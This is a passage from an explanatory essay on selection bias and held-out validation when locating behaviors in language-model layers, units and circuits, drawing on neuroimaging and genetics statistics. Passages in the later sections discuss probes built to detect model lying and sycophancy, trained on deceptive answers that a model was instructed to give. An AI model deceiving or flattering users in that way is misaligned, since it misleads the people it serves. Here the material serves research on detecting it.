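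For two layers tested on the same prompts, the comparison should be paired. Only prompts that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose layer 20 classifies 154 of the 200 prompts correctly and layer 12 classifies 140. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 78 prompts, with layer 20 right on 46 of them and layer 12 on 32. Equally good layers would produce a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. If their errors are closely related, they might disagree on only 20 prompts, with layer 20 right on 17. Equally good layers would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.3% of the time. Because the total scores are the same in both cases, the comparison requires the results for each prompt.

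Hung and Fithian (2016), in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*, prove that in many standard settings such a test needs no correction, even though the data chose which layer to test. To check that the winner is truly the best, it is enough to compare it with the runner-up in an ordinary two-tailed test, however many candidates there were. They illustrate this with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in which the leading candidate had 276 supporters and the next had 214, which gives p = 0.006.

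Their result does not cover layers that share test prompts and have errors correlated to different degrees. Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, extends it to that case, assuming roughly normal scores and a good estimate of the correlations. The researcher divides the winner's lead over each other layer by the standard error of that lead, and tests the smallest result. The smallest result may not come from the runner-up, because a layer further behind can be harder to tell apart from the winner if its errors are unrelated to the winner's. A similar test checks whether a group of layers beats all the rest, by comparing each layer inside the group with each one outside it. In the invented experiment, these tests would nearly always fail to confirm a winner, as they should, because every layer has a true score of 0.70. The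 winner's lead over the runner-up there averages about three prompts in 200.

A weak signal spread over many places can look like a strong signal in a few. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated a slice of brain in which about 72% of 4,713 voxels correlated weakly (0.05 to 0.14) with a personality trait. Simulated samples of 30 people showed large correlations in a few scattered spots. The same happened with real scans of 485 people. In the full group, the voxel most closely related to agreeableness had a correlation of 0.25. In random groups of 30, the highest correlations were much larger, and their locations almost never matched from one group to the next. Cremers and colleagues call this a localizationist bias.

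Noise exaggerates both the highest score and the differences between locations. *The Hidden Landscape of Missed Effects in Human Functional Neuroimaging* (Noble, Shearer and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 63 studies of typical design with data from 52,979 people and found that measured effects vary more across the brain than true effects do. The excess shrinks as samples grow, which made it possible to estimate the true spread. A plot of probe accuracy by layer has the same problem. If all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 0.70 and each is tested on 200 prompts, their scores will still have a standard deviation of about 0.032, enough to produce convincing peaks in the plot.

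### Related layers and effective candidates

The calculation so far assumes that the layers' errors are independent, but in a real transformer they are not. Each layer adds to the residual stream it receives, so neighboring layers hold much of the same information. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that probe directions in adjacent late layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. A probe trained at any layer from about the 26th onward also predicted well at the others in that range. In the puzzle-solving model of *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), probes trained at layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly throughout the middle layers without retraining, although probes from layers 1 to 3 did not transfer to later ones. These results suggest that probes at neighboring layers often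 fail on the same prompts, but they don't measure how often, which is what matters for the calculation.

In a simple case, the errors of any two layers have correlation r. Each error is then the sum of a part shared by all layers and a layer-specific part. The shared part shifts every score equally and averages zero, so only the layer-specific parts, with standard deviation s√(1 − r), inflate the expected maximum. At r = 0.8, the expected best score in the no-signal experiment falls from 0.573 to 0.533, about what three or four independent layers would give. The chance that some layer passes an uncorrected test falls from 81% to 22%, about what five independent layers would give.

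Geneticists face this problem when they test neighboring variants in DNA, and they estimate an effective number of independent tests. One formula in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* is

effective number = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/m),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. They are all equal when the tests are unrelated, which makes the effective number m. When the tests are identical, one eigenvalue equals m and the rest are zero, which makes the effective number 1. For 32 layers with r = 0.8 the formula gives 12. Another eigenvalue formula, which agreed well with simulations in *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies*, gives 8. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* instead counts the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance,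 which here would be 16.

These answers differ from one another and from the three to five found directly, so the effective number is only a rough guide. It also depends on what is being calculated, because correlation may reduce the expected best score and the chance of a false alarm by different amounts. Geneticists developed their formulas to set significance thresholds, and using one to predict how much selection inflates a score would give too high an estimate in this example.

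### Clear winners and groups of winners

The inflation also shrinks when the candidates really differ, because luck then decides the winner less often. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes that the bias is worst when many candidates are close to the top. The correction it proposes fades away as the winner's lead grows. A formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) puts a number on this. If true scores vary between candidates with standard deviation t, and the noise has standard deviation s, then

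expected inflation = s²/√(s² + t²) × (largest error for m candidates, in standard errors).

Setting t = 0 gives the earlier result. For 32 layers with an average true accuracy of 0.70, tested on 200 prompts, the inflation is 0.067 when the layers are equally accurate, 0.047 when the spread in their true accuracies equals the noise, and 0.030 when that spread is twice the noise.

Researchers often select a group of components instead of one. Averaging the scores of the top k reduces the inflation, because luck raises the lower-ranked candidates' scores less. In the no-signal experiment, the best layer averages 0.573 and the top five together average 0.552. Combining the components into one predictor, however, can increase the inflation. Suppose the 51 best of the 1,024 guessing heads, whose scores average about 0.57, vote on each of the 200 prompts. The majority will be right about 85% of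 the time on those prompts, because the heads' lucky guesses add up, but 50% of the time on new ones. The same accumulation raised the accuracy of Kriegeskorte and colleagues' classifier, which decoded a task from random numbers.

### Inflated estimates and false positives

An estimate can be inflated without being a false positive. In the experiment with every layer at 0.70, it is correct to report a signal, but the figure of 0.77 is too high. In the experiment with no signal, the estimate is also too high, and reporting a signal is a false positive.

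Selection produces false positives if the test doesn't account for it. In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) give the example of scientists who measure many quantities but test only those whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. Among the tested quantities whose true value is zero, a nominal 5% test is wrong about 16% of the time. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 standard errors brings the rate back to 5%.

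Correcting the threshold for the number of layers tested does not remove the inflation in a selected layer's score, and can increase it. In the example with 32 layers and 200 prompts, suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 0.60 and the rest perform at chance. An uncorrected 5% test requires a score above 0.558. The informative layer passes about 89% of the time, and its score averages 0.61 when it does. Dividing the 5% among the 32 layers raises the required score to 0.604. The layer then passes a little under half the time, and its average score when it passes rises to 0.63. Yarkoni described the same effect in small brain-imaging studies, as did Cremers and colleagues.

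*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* measured how far selection inflates estimated effects in genetics. Researchers divided UK Biobank data into three equal parts, 100 times over, and searched one part each time for genetic variants linked to body mass index. They required p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, a threshold strict enough for about a million tests. Some variants still appeared up to five times as influential in the repetitions where they passed as they did on average. For variants that reached p = 10⁻¹³ or lower at least once, the inflation was under 25%. Similarly, a layer that far exceeds its threshold probably has a nearly accurate score.

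Confidence intervals do not solve the problem unless they account for the selection. In the no-signal experiment, the ordinary 90% interval around the best layer's score would contain the true value of 0.50 only 19% of the time. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated similar searches and found that such intervals contained the winner's true value less than 1% of the time when there was no signal and 88.8% of the time when the signal was strong. They also tested intervals widened to account for the number of candidates, in a case where one candidate was truly better than the rest. These contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won, which is equivalent to choosing the wrong location.

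## Choosing a location on one part of the data and scoring it on another

Scoring the chosen location on held-out data removes selection bias. In the experiment with 32 layers and no signal, it would bring the best layer's score back to 0.50 on average. This method doesn't require estimating the number of effective candidates. But the held-out prompts must be separate from the prompts used to choose the location, which is hard to ensure, and splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for each step.

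### Training, validation and test sets

Localization studies usually need three sets of data, because researchers use data twice before the final measurement:

1. On the training set, fit a probe or compute a steering direction at every layer.
2. On the validation set, compare the results and choose a layer. Settle everything else that could affect the score here too, such as the steering strength, the token to read, and the threshold above which the probe counts a statement as false.
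3. On the test set, score the chosen combination once.

The chosen location's validation score is inflated because the location was selected for that score, so it shouldn't be reported as the result. Researchers sometimes forget that the threshold must also be chosen without the test set. A researcher who fixes the layer in advance but then picks the threshold with the highest test accuracy has still selected on the test set.

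Scoring the chosen layer only once matters because researchers who get a disappointing test result may be tempted to go back and try another layer. If they do, the test set has become a second validation set, and they need a new test set. Scoring every layer on the test set is harmless if researchers keep the layer they chose on the validation set, and it lets readers see whether that layer stands out.

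### Nested cross-validation

With only 300 labeled examples, three equal sets would have 100 each. Nested cross-validation makes better use of them by letting every example serve in a final test once. For a search over 32 layers, the steps are:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds of 60.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 240 examples into four inner folds.
3. At each layer, train a probe on three inner folds and score it on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each inner fold supplies a score once, and average the scores.
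4. Choose the layer with the highest average, and train a new probe there on all 240 examples.
5. Score that probe on the 60 examples set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds, and average the five final scores.

This requires training 5 × (32 × 4 + 1) = 645 small probes, which takes little compute because the researcher records the model's activations only once. The researcher also has to make any other selection, such as keeping the 100 most informative neurons, inside the loop. Otherwise, information from the held-out data will leak into the selection, as it did in Kriegeskorte and colleagues' choice of voxels.

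The five rounds may choose different layers, so the final average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The choices themselves are also evidence about where the behavior is located. If the rounds choose layers 14, 14, 15, 13 and 14, there is some support for a location around layer 14, but if they choose 4, 19, 11, 27 and 8, there is almost no support for any location, however good the average score. Any two rounds share three quarters of their 240 examples, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be.

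Even when a layer is chosen using separate folds, the test data can easily influence the choice through the probes' training. *Character Information in Language Models* divided words into three folds and, for each test fold, chose the layer that had scored best on the other two. But the probes that produced those scores had been trained partly on the test fold, so the test words had some influence on the choice. The researchers acknowledge this, and the effect is probably small because there were only 12 layers to choose from.

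### Keeping related examples together

Dividing prompts at random is often not enough. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to test whether a model represents which cities are in Europe, using 20 sentences about each of 50 cities. A random split puts sentences about Lyon in both the training set and the test set. The probe can then do well on the test by learning that Lyon goes with "yes", without finding anything about Europe. To prevent this, the researcher has to keep all the sentences about a city in the same set.

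*Character Information in Language Models* reports this problem from the development of its method, which trained probes to identify a word's most frequent letter using a pool of about 100 words. Under random splits, which could put the same word in both training and test data, accuracy in one model was 1.000, with the peak at layer 2. When each word was kept within a single fold, accuracy fell to 0.358, barely above the 0.309 that comes from always giving the most common answer. Leakage can therefore produce a false location as well as a false score. The 0.358 was also misleading, because each fold had only about 26 training words. With a pool of 6,000 words, and still no word in two folds, the probe reached 0.845. The paper notes that these runs also differed in the number of examples and the spacing of the probed layers.

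Different words can still share tokens. If a tokenizer ends both "walking" and "talking" with the token "ing", a probe for the last letter can learn from one word that this token ends in "g" and apply that to the other. The same study held out words but not tokens, and it notes that some of the information it found may reflect this. Contrast pairs can also overlap across a split. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used the same facts with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive, and kept both versions of each fact in the same fold.

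A probe can learn to recognize a prompt template instead of a behavior if the template varies with the label. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is true. In their main dataset, the model answers truthfully as a helpful assistant, and falsely when a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) tells it to play a flat-earther, an astrologer or a similar character. A probe that only recognized the system prompt would get a perfect score, even on questions it had never seen. The researchers also tested the probes with both answers placed under the same character's prompt. One published probe fell from an area under the ROC curve of 0.901 to 0.328, and another from 0.862 to 0.438, both worse than guessing. The change also made the true answers less likely than the false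 ones and less obedient to the prompt, so losing the system prompt as a cue may explain only part of the drop.

A template that every example shares can also mislead, because testing on those examples doesn't reveal what happens without it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a network's activations at one of nine numbered sentences and trained probes to tell which one. In networks with random weights, the probes were right on 21% to 29% of new numbered lists, against 11% for guessing. When the researchers removed the numbering from the same lists, accuracy fell to between 11% and 12%. Removing it also shortened the text and shifted every token, so the probes may not have relied on the numbering itself.

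Templates can even determine where a behavior seems to be. The same study of safety-relevant behaviors trained probes to detect sycophancy, using replies such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" to a user who has just made that false claim. The sycophantic and candid replies shared an opening and usually differed only in the final word. Probes that used only the last token did best, although probes that used every token generally did better for the other two behaviors. The last-token probe also did best on held-out arithmetic questions, but these followed the same template. Holding out whole templates would have been a stronger test, for the same reason that researchers score circuits on other variants of their prompts.

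### How large the bias is

The inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* is unsurprising with 12 candidate layers and about 800 examples per task. If all 12 layers had a true accuracy of 0.80 and unrelated errors, the expected inflation would be 1.63 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 800), or 0.023. The bias is smaller for real layers because they differ in quality and share much of their information. The true figure may be slightly above 0.019, because the layer choice used for comparison was not perfectly nested.

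Selecting single neurons is far riskier. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one concept, such as Paris. They measured selectivity by d′, the difference between a neuron's average responses to the concept and to other material, divided by the spread of its responses. In a representative model, the selected neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to select them and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was lower than the d′ they obtained for made-up concepts.

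The number of candidates and the noise in each measurement explain most of the difference between the two studies. Suppose a model has 300,000 neurons, none of which responds to Paris in particular, and a researcher measures each on five sentences about Paris and ten others. If the responses are independent and normally distributed, the neuron that looks most selective will have a d′ of about 4 on those sentences, but its expected d′ on new sentences is zero. A layer probe's accuracy is less noisy because it averages over hundreds of examples, and the researcher has only a dozen or so layers to choose from.

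### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues' neuron result was part of a larger audit, in which they checked whether four reported similarities between language models and brains still appeared when measured in other reasonable ways. They used 17 open models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters.

In their main experiment, they steered models with a direction for Paris, computed by comparing sentences about Paris with neutral ones. They added this direction while the model read a neutral prompt such as "My favourite ... is". With an ordinary set of choices, steering seemed to work better in larger models, as the effect rose steadily across five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. This pattern could easily be mistaken for an ability that emerges with size.

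Three choices combined to produce it:

- The researchers added the raw direction, multiplied by the same number in every model. But models differ in how large their activations are. The direction's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the length of the activation vector, with no clear relation to model size, so each model received a different dose.
- They measured the probability of a Paris word as the first token, without checking whether words for a comparable concept had become more likely too.
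- They used a fixed layer and strength for all models.

To equalize the dose, Wu and colleagues rescaled the direction to a set fraction of the activation's length:

new activation = h + c × |h| × (d / |d|),

where h is the original activation, d is the direction, and c is the chosen strength. They also switched to a stricter measure. A concept now passed only if its direction made its own words more likely relative to those of a matched concept (Tokyo, for Paris), the matched concept's direction did the reverse, and random directions did neither.

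They then tried 15 combinations of layer and steering strength (three depths and five strengths) on 24 concepts divided into four folds. For each fold, they picked the combination with the largest average effect on the other 18 concepts and scored it on the remaining six. The share of concepts that passed was 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75 in the five models, from smallest to largest. At a fixed point two thirds of the way through the model, the shares had been 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, which might suggest that steering fails in larger models. But those shares apparently come from an earlier set of eight concepts, where a single concept moves the share by 0.125, so some of the difference may be due to the larger sample.

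In every model, the best of the three depths tested was the deepest, about 80% of the way through. A separate sweep showed the effect growing with depth, so the best layer may be later still. When the best option is at the edge of the search range, the range was usually too narrow.

With the corrected procedure, the effect grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes both zero and moderate growth, so Wu and colleagues rightly report no detectable trend. They estimate that ruling out moderate growth would take three to four times as many concepts or models. They also found that the stricter measure alone made the trend insignificant, even with raw units and a fixed layer. The audit therefore removes the evidence that steering improves with model size, but does not show that steering stays constant.

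For the other similarities, the rule used to select neurons mattered more than the data used to score them. Monkeys and humans have neurons that respond most to a particular number and less to numbers on either side, which gives a bell-shaped curve. Wu and colleagues looked for such neurons in language models by recording each model's neurons on the prompt "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40. When they ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, every top neuron was monotonic, meaning that its response only rose or only fell as the number increased. But a neuron with a bell-shaped curve has little linear correlation with the number, so this ranking was very unlikely to place one near the top.

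They then ranked neurons by how well a curve with one bend predicted their responses to held-out numbers. Up to 43% of the top 30 neurons now had bell-shaped responses. Such neurons were common in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families and rare in Qwen. Held-out data could not have exposed the original mistake, because neurons picked for a straight-line relation usually show one on new numbers too.

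The results for language were similarly fragile. The researchers looked for neurons that matter more for Chinese or for English, switched off the top-ranked ones, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting held-out sentences in each language. They first ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect on the model's error. Switching off the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the "English" neurons hurt English more in only five. By this ranking, only Chinese appeared to have its own neurons. When they instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how differently they fired for the two languages, each result held in seven. Wu and colleagues say the asymmetry flips, but by these counts it disappears. They are confident only that most models contain some neurons that matter more for one language.

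One similarity that held in every model was that probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities they had not been trained on. They explained between 43% and 68% of the variation, but close to none after the researchers shuffled the coordinates. This analysis did not require selecting neurons or choosing how strongly to intervene.

### Choices in other recent studies

A researcher who chooses a layer on separate data still has to decide what to do if the choice looks wrong. For each probe, Von Klinski and colleagues chose the layer with the highest validation score, taking the earliest if several tied. For two published lie detectors in an 80-layer model, this rule gave layers 4 and 5, counting from zero. They instead used layers 22 and 36, chosen on a separate role-play dataset, and reported the early layers in an appendix. For one of the detectors, switching to the later layer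 raised the score on their main dataset from 0.645 to 0.862.

Overruling a selection rule after seeing its choice is normally a bad sign, but here the researchers were trying to help probes that competed with their own, they followed the original designers' method, and readers can compare the results. The rule probably failed because the validation data were too easy. One of the two detectors learned from identical statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and an early layer could separate the two cases by the instruction alone.

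Rubin and colleagues chose settings on two random samples of prompts and scored them on a third, then rotated the samples. They note that the three resulting scores are not independent, because each sample also helped to choose the settings for the other two. For their main comparison, however, they used one fixed setting, which they acknowledge picking after looking at the whole sweep. With the disturbance at the first layer, the trained model named the disturbed sentence correctly 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. With the disturbance at layer 6, these figures were 37.7% and 83.1%. Each figure comes from 1,080 trials, so chance explains very little of the difference. Someone could therefore make the gap between probe and model look large or small by choosing the layer. Rubin and colleagues limit this risk by reporting both settings, and their rotating procedure had also selected the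 first layer for the model's answers all three times.

Even when researchers choose a layer on one part of the data and score it on another, the choice can be almost arbitrary. In the study of safety-relevant behaviors, cross-validation on the training data picked layer 12 of 32 for deception, but layer 13 tied with it at 1.000 and every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. For sycophancy, the location also depended on whether the researchers wanted to detect the behavior or change it. Using training data for both choices, they found that layer 19 was best for detection and layers 6 to 10 were the best block for steering.

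### A benchmark with hidden test data

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts, has a private test set, so keeping test data separate is not left entirely to individual researchers. Researchers find a circuit or concept on a training set, tune their method on a validation set, and check progress on a public test set. They then submit the result to a server, which scores it on the private set that they never see. For indirect object identification, the private prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public sets, so a circuit that depends on particular names should score lower.

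For the part of the benchmark that locates concepts, Mueller and colleagues report how their own baseline methods score at the best layer and on average over all layers. These two scores can rank methods in opposite orders. In one test, they swapped information about the answer to a science question between two runs of Google's Gemma 2 model and counted how often the output changed as predicted. Swapping a layer's entire activation worked 100% of the time at the best layer and 63% on average. A method that learns which directions to swap worked 94% of the time at its best layer and 88% on average.

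### When the score itself is wrong

Splitting the data makes a score accurate for new prompts of the same kind, but doesn't ensure that it is the right score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this for circuit faithfulness in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They found circuits using one set of prompts, scored their faithfulness on 100 others, and measured their behavior on 100 more. Faithfulness was how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's when signals from other prompts replaced everything outside the circuit. Behavior was how often the circuit gave the full model's answer or, in a task about years, a valid one.

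The researchers compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same discovery method. On four tasks in pretrained models, the more faithful circuit behaved worse on the test prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. The loss in those pairs averaged only one or two prompts in 100, so some of the reversals may be luck. But when the researchers measured faithfulness by replacing signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 38% to 44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss was nearly 12 prompts in 100.

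Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replacement signals. The parts of a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model. When that input is replaced, a circuit may score well because it works well with the replacements rather than because it matches how the model works. To test this, they took 100 reversals that had persisted on both validation and test prompts, and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration made the score favor the better circuit on both sets of prompts. This count is a little inflated because they tried up to 50 restorations per case. The result still supports their explanation, and more data would not have corrected the original scores. Better behavior also doesn't prove that a circuit is the right one, since a circuit can produce the model's answers through a different computation.

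### The cost in statistical power

When data are limited, splitting them can force the choice that Nichols described, between finding an effect and measuring it. In the earlier example with one informative layer among 32, a search using all 200 prompts and a corrected threshold would find that layer about 45% of the time. Suppose the researcher instead uses 100 prompts to choose a layer and the other 100 to test it. The researcher will choose the informative layer about 48% of the time, and it will then pass an ordinary 5% test about 64% of the time, so both steps will succeed only 31% of the time.

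With 800 prompts, the split would succeed about 96% of the time and the corrected search nearly always, so splitting lowers the success rate only slightly when data are plentiful. The split also avoids the corrected search's inflated score. The informative layer's score on a separate test set averages 0.60, the true figure, as long as the researcher reports it whether or not it passes.

If all the prompts about a concept or word must stay in the same part of the data, adding prompts does not always help, because the number of concepts or words limits what the split can show. Wu and colleagues could have written hundreds more sentences about Paris, but their estimate of how steering changes with size would still have rested on 24 concepts and five models. Someone deciding whether a dataset is large enough to split should count its cities, words or concepts as well as its prompts.

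## Functional localizers: finding units by contrasting two sets of stimuli

Brain scientists often run a short extra scan just to choose the region, instead of splitting the data from one experiment. This scan, called a functional localizer, compares responses to two sets of stimuli, such as sentences and strings of non-words, and the researchers keep the voxels that respond more to one set. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to language models, using the same sentences and non-words. Choosing units with separate data keeps the later measurement from being circular, but the units may still not do the job researchers name them after.

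### Sentences and non-words in the scanner

The standard language localizer comes from a 2010 paper by Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. Volunteers in a scanner read sentences and strings of non-words matched to them. For each person, the researchers keep the voxels that respond more to the sentences, which lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. They then measure only those voxels in a different experiment, for instance while the same person does arithmetic or listens to music. The voxels respond much less to either than to language.

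This shows what the region responds to, but the evidence that people need it for language, and mainly for language, comes from patients. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' summary, people with damage confined to these areas have serious trouble with language but can largely still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believe.

### The dispute over separate localizers

Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the use of separate localizers in *Divide and conquer*, part of a debate in *NeuroImage* over whether researchers should run them. A few minutes of scanning are enough to find areas such as the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, in any normal person, but their exact location differs between people. Averaging many people at fixed coordinates therefore mixes voxels inside the area with voxels outside it. According to *Subject-specific functional localizers increase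 sensitivity and functional resolution of multi-subject analyses*, this makes real responses harder to detect and neighboring areas harder to tell apart. A localizer also reduces the number of tests from tens of thousands of voxels to a handful of regions, so researchers lose less statistical power to corrections for multiple comparisons.

In *A critique of functional localisers* (2006), Karl Friston and colleagues argued that a localizer often consists of conditions removed from a larger experiment. Suppose a localizer compares faces with houses, and the main experiment compares attended faces with ignored ones. The complete experiment would also include attended and ignored houses. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether attention raises the localized area's response to faces in particular or to pictures in general.

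The complete version, called a factorial design, can also make the localizer unnecessary. The researcher can choose voxels by their response to faces minus houses, then compare attended with ignored pictures in the same scans. If every condition has the same amount of data and the noise in one image is unrelated to the noise in the next, this comparison meets the criterion for independence that Kriegeskorte and colleagues later set out. Choosing voxels this way would then inflate only the difference between faces and houses. Friston and colleagues concluded that localizers are sometimes unnecessary and can bias the description of what a region does. Friston and Henson (2006), replying to Saxe and colleagues, expected brain-imaging practice to settle the dispute.

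Both positions apply to language models. A unit in one model has no obvious counterpart in another, so researchers have to find the units in each model separately, as Saxe and colleagues recommend for people. But the language localizer also leaves out conditions, as Friston and colleagues complained. It compares sentences, which have real words and grammar, with strings of non-words, which have neither. It omits scrambled sentences, which have real words without grammar, and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which have grammar but made-up content words. A unit that responds only to familiar words could therefore pass the localizer as easily as one that responds to grammar.

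### From voxels to units

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the localizer to 18 models and removed the selected units in ten of them. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Run 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words through the model, recording every unit's activation at the last token.
2. Compute a t-statistic for each unit, which measures how far its responses to the two sets differ.
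3. Keep the 1% of units with the highest values.
4. Remove those units and test the model on language benchmarks.
5. Repeat the test after removing the same number of units chosen at random from the rest.

A unit here is one entry in the residual stream at the end of one layer, so the same entry in neighboring layers counts as several closely related units. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units, of which the researchers keep 1,310.

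Step 2 uses Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two sets to have different variances:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s_S²/n_S + s_N²/n_N),

where s_S² and s_N² are the variances of the unit's responses to each set, and n_S and n_N are the numbers of stimuli.

Removing the selected 1% of units lowered the average score on three language benchmarks by 28.5 percentage points across the ten models, compared with 2.4 points for random units. Removing only the top 0.125% lowered it by 12.3 points, compared with 0.3 for random units. In Google's Gemma-2B, removing the top 46 units lowered the score from 69.7% to 45.4%. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing the top 163 lowered it by less than two points. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", models without their language units mostly produced gibberish. AlKhamissi and colleagues published the work in April 2025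 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

They held out both stimuli and tasks. The benchmarks don't involve telling sentences from non-words, and the researchers also measured the selected units on new stimuli, including scrambled and Jabberwocky sentences. As in the brain, the units responded most to ordinary sentences. They also responded more to language than to equations or computer code. The preference is therefore real, and noise in the localizer data cannot explain the damage.

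*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers another explanation. A few entries in a model's vectors can be up to 20 times larger than the others in the same layer, and recording their values imprecisely can be enough to ruin the model. If the localizer picks such outliers, setting them to zero will damage everything the model does. The localizer wouldn't select a unit just for having large activations, because the t-statistic divides by the spread of the responses, but it would select an outlier that also distinguishes sentences from non-words. A random 1% of units would contain few outliers, so a fairer comparison would use random units matched to the selected ones for typical activation size.

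Ablating the language units also impaired tasks other than language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without these units can't understand the question, so it can't do any task presented in words. Patients with damaged language areas can often still do arithmetic. The ablations therefore show that the models need these units for language, but not that they need them only for language.

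### A top 1% always exists

Step 3 returns 1,310 units whether or not the model distinguishes the two sets of stimuli. If all 131,072 units produced independent noise, the top 1% would have t-statistics above 2.3, averaging about 2.7. Each selected unit would pass an ordinary 5% test, but their average t-statistic on new stimuli would be zero. With the same noise, a threshold corrected for the number of units would select no units about 95% of the time.

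Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) used such a threshold in *TopoLM*. They built a small language model whose units have positions on a grid, and trained it to give neighboring units similar responses, as in the brain. They then compared the units' responses to 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words in every attention and feed-forward block. They kept every unit that passed a significance test corrected to limit the expected share of false discoveries across all layers to 5%.

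The units that passed the tests formed several clusters. The researchers measured the clusters' responses to different stimuli, and these mostly matched the brain's pattern. Before running the tests, the researchers had blurred the activations across neighboring units to imitate a scanner, so some units may have passed because of their neighbors. The result is better evidence that the clusters are language-selective than that any single unit in them is.

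A threshold has the opposite weakness when data are plentiful, because much of a model might pass it. With 240 stimuli in each set, a unit whose average responses to the two sets differ by half a standard deviation has an expected t-statistic of about 5.5, enough to pass even a strict correction for 131,072 tests. Keeping a fixed percentage of units makes the sets of selected units equal in size, which helps when comparing ablations, but the percentage is arbitrary. Researchers can combine the two rules by requiring significance and then capping the number of units.

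### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. The multiple demand network responds more when a task is harder, so they compared 100 hard additions and subtractions with 100 easy ones. The theory of mind network responds when people think about what others believe, so they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. They then removed the top 1% of units from each of ten models and tested the models on mathematics problems or on stories about where a character will look for an object.

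The following averages come from their results for each model. The language tests used a partly different set of ten models.

| Localizer | Intact model | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 73.3% | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| Multiple demand | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Theory of mind | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |

On average, removing the theory of mind units did almost exactly as much damage as removing random ones. On the false-belief questions alone, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 7.9 for random units, and did more damage in seven of the ten models. Some models could hardly have shown an effect. For example, Falcon-7B with all its units intact scored 24.8% on the four-choice mathematics problems, which is no better than guessing.

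AlKhamissi and colleagues describe these results as mixed and report all of them. But they also report statistically significant effects for the three models that showed specialization for reasoning and the four that showed it for theory of mind. These p-values are circular because the researchers apparently chose the models by the same effect they then tested, which reintroduced selection bias even though the stimuli and tasks were separate.

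Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They used the same two localizers and six benchmarks, three for theory of mind and three for mathematical reasoning, so they too held out both stimuli and tasks. They compared removing the top 1% of units with removing the bottom 1% and each of 15 random sets. Across the benchmarks, removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the bottom or random units. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units did significantly more damage than removing the top or random ones. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, removing the units from the arithmetic localizer did more damage than removing those from the theory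 of mind localizer.

In their appendix, Jamaa and colleagues define the bottom units as those with the lowest t-statistics, and the lowest values are strongly negative. Such units respond more to easy arithmetic than to hard arithmetic, so a model may well use them for mathematics. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least active units, which is inaccurate and makes their importance look surprising. The comparison with random units avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence against the localizers.

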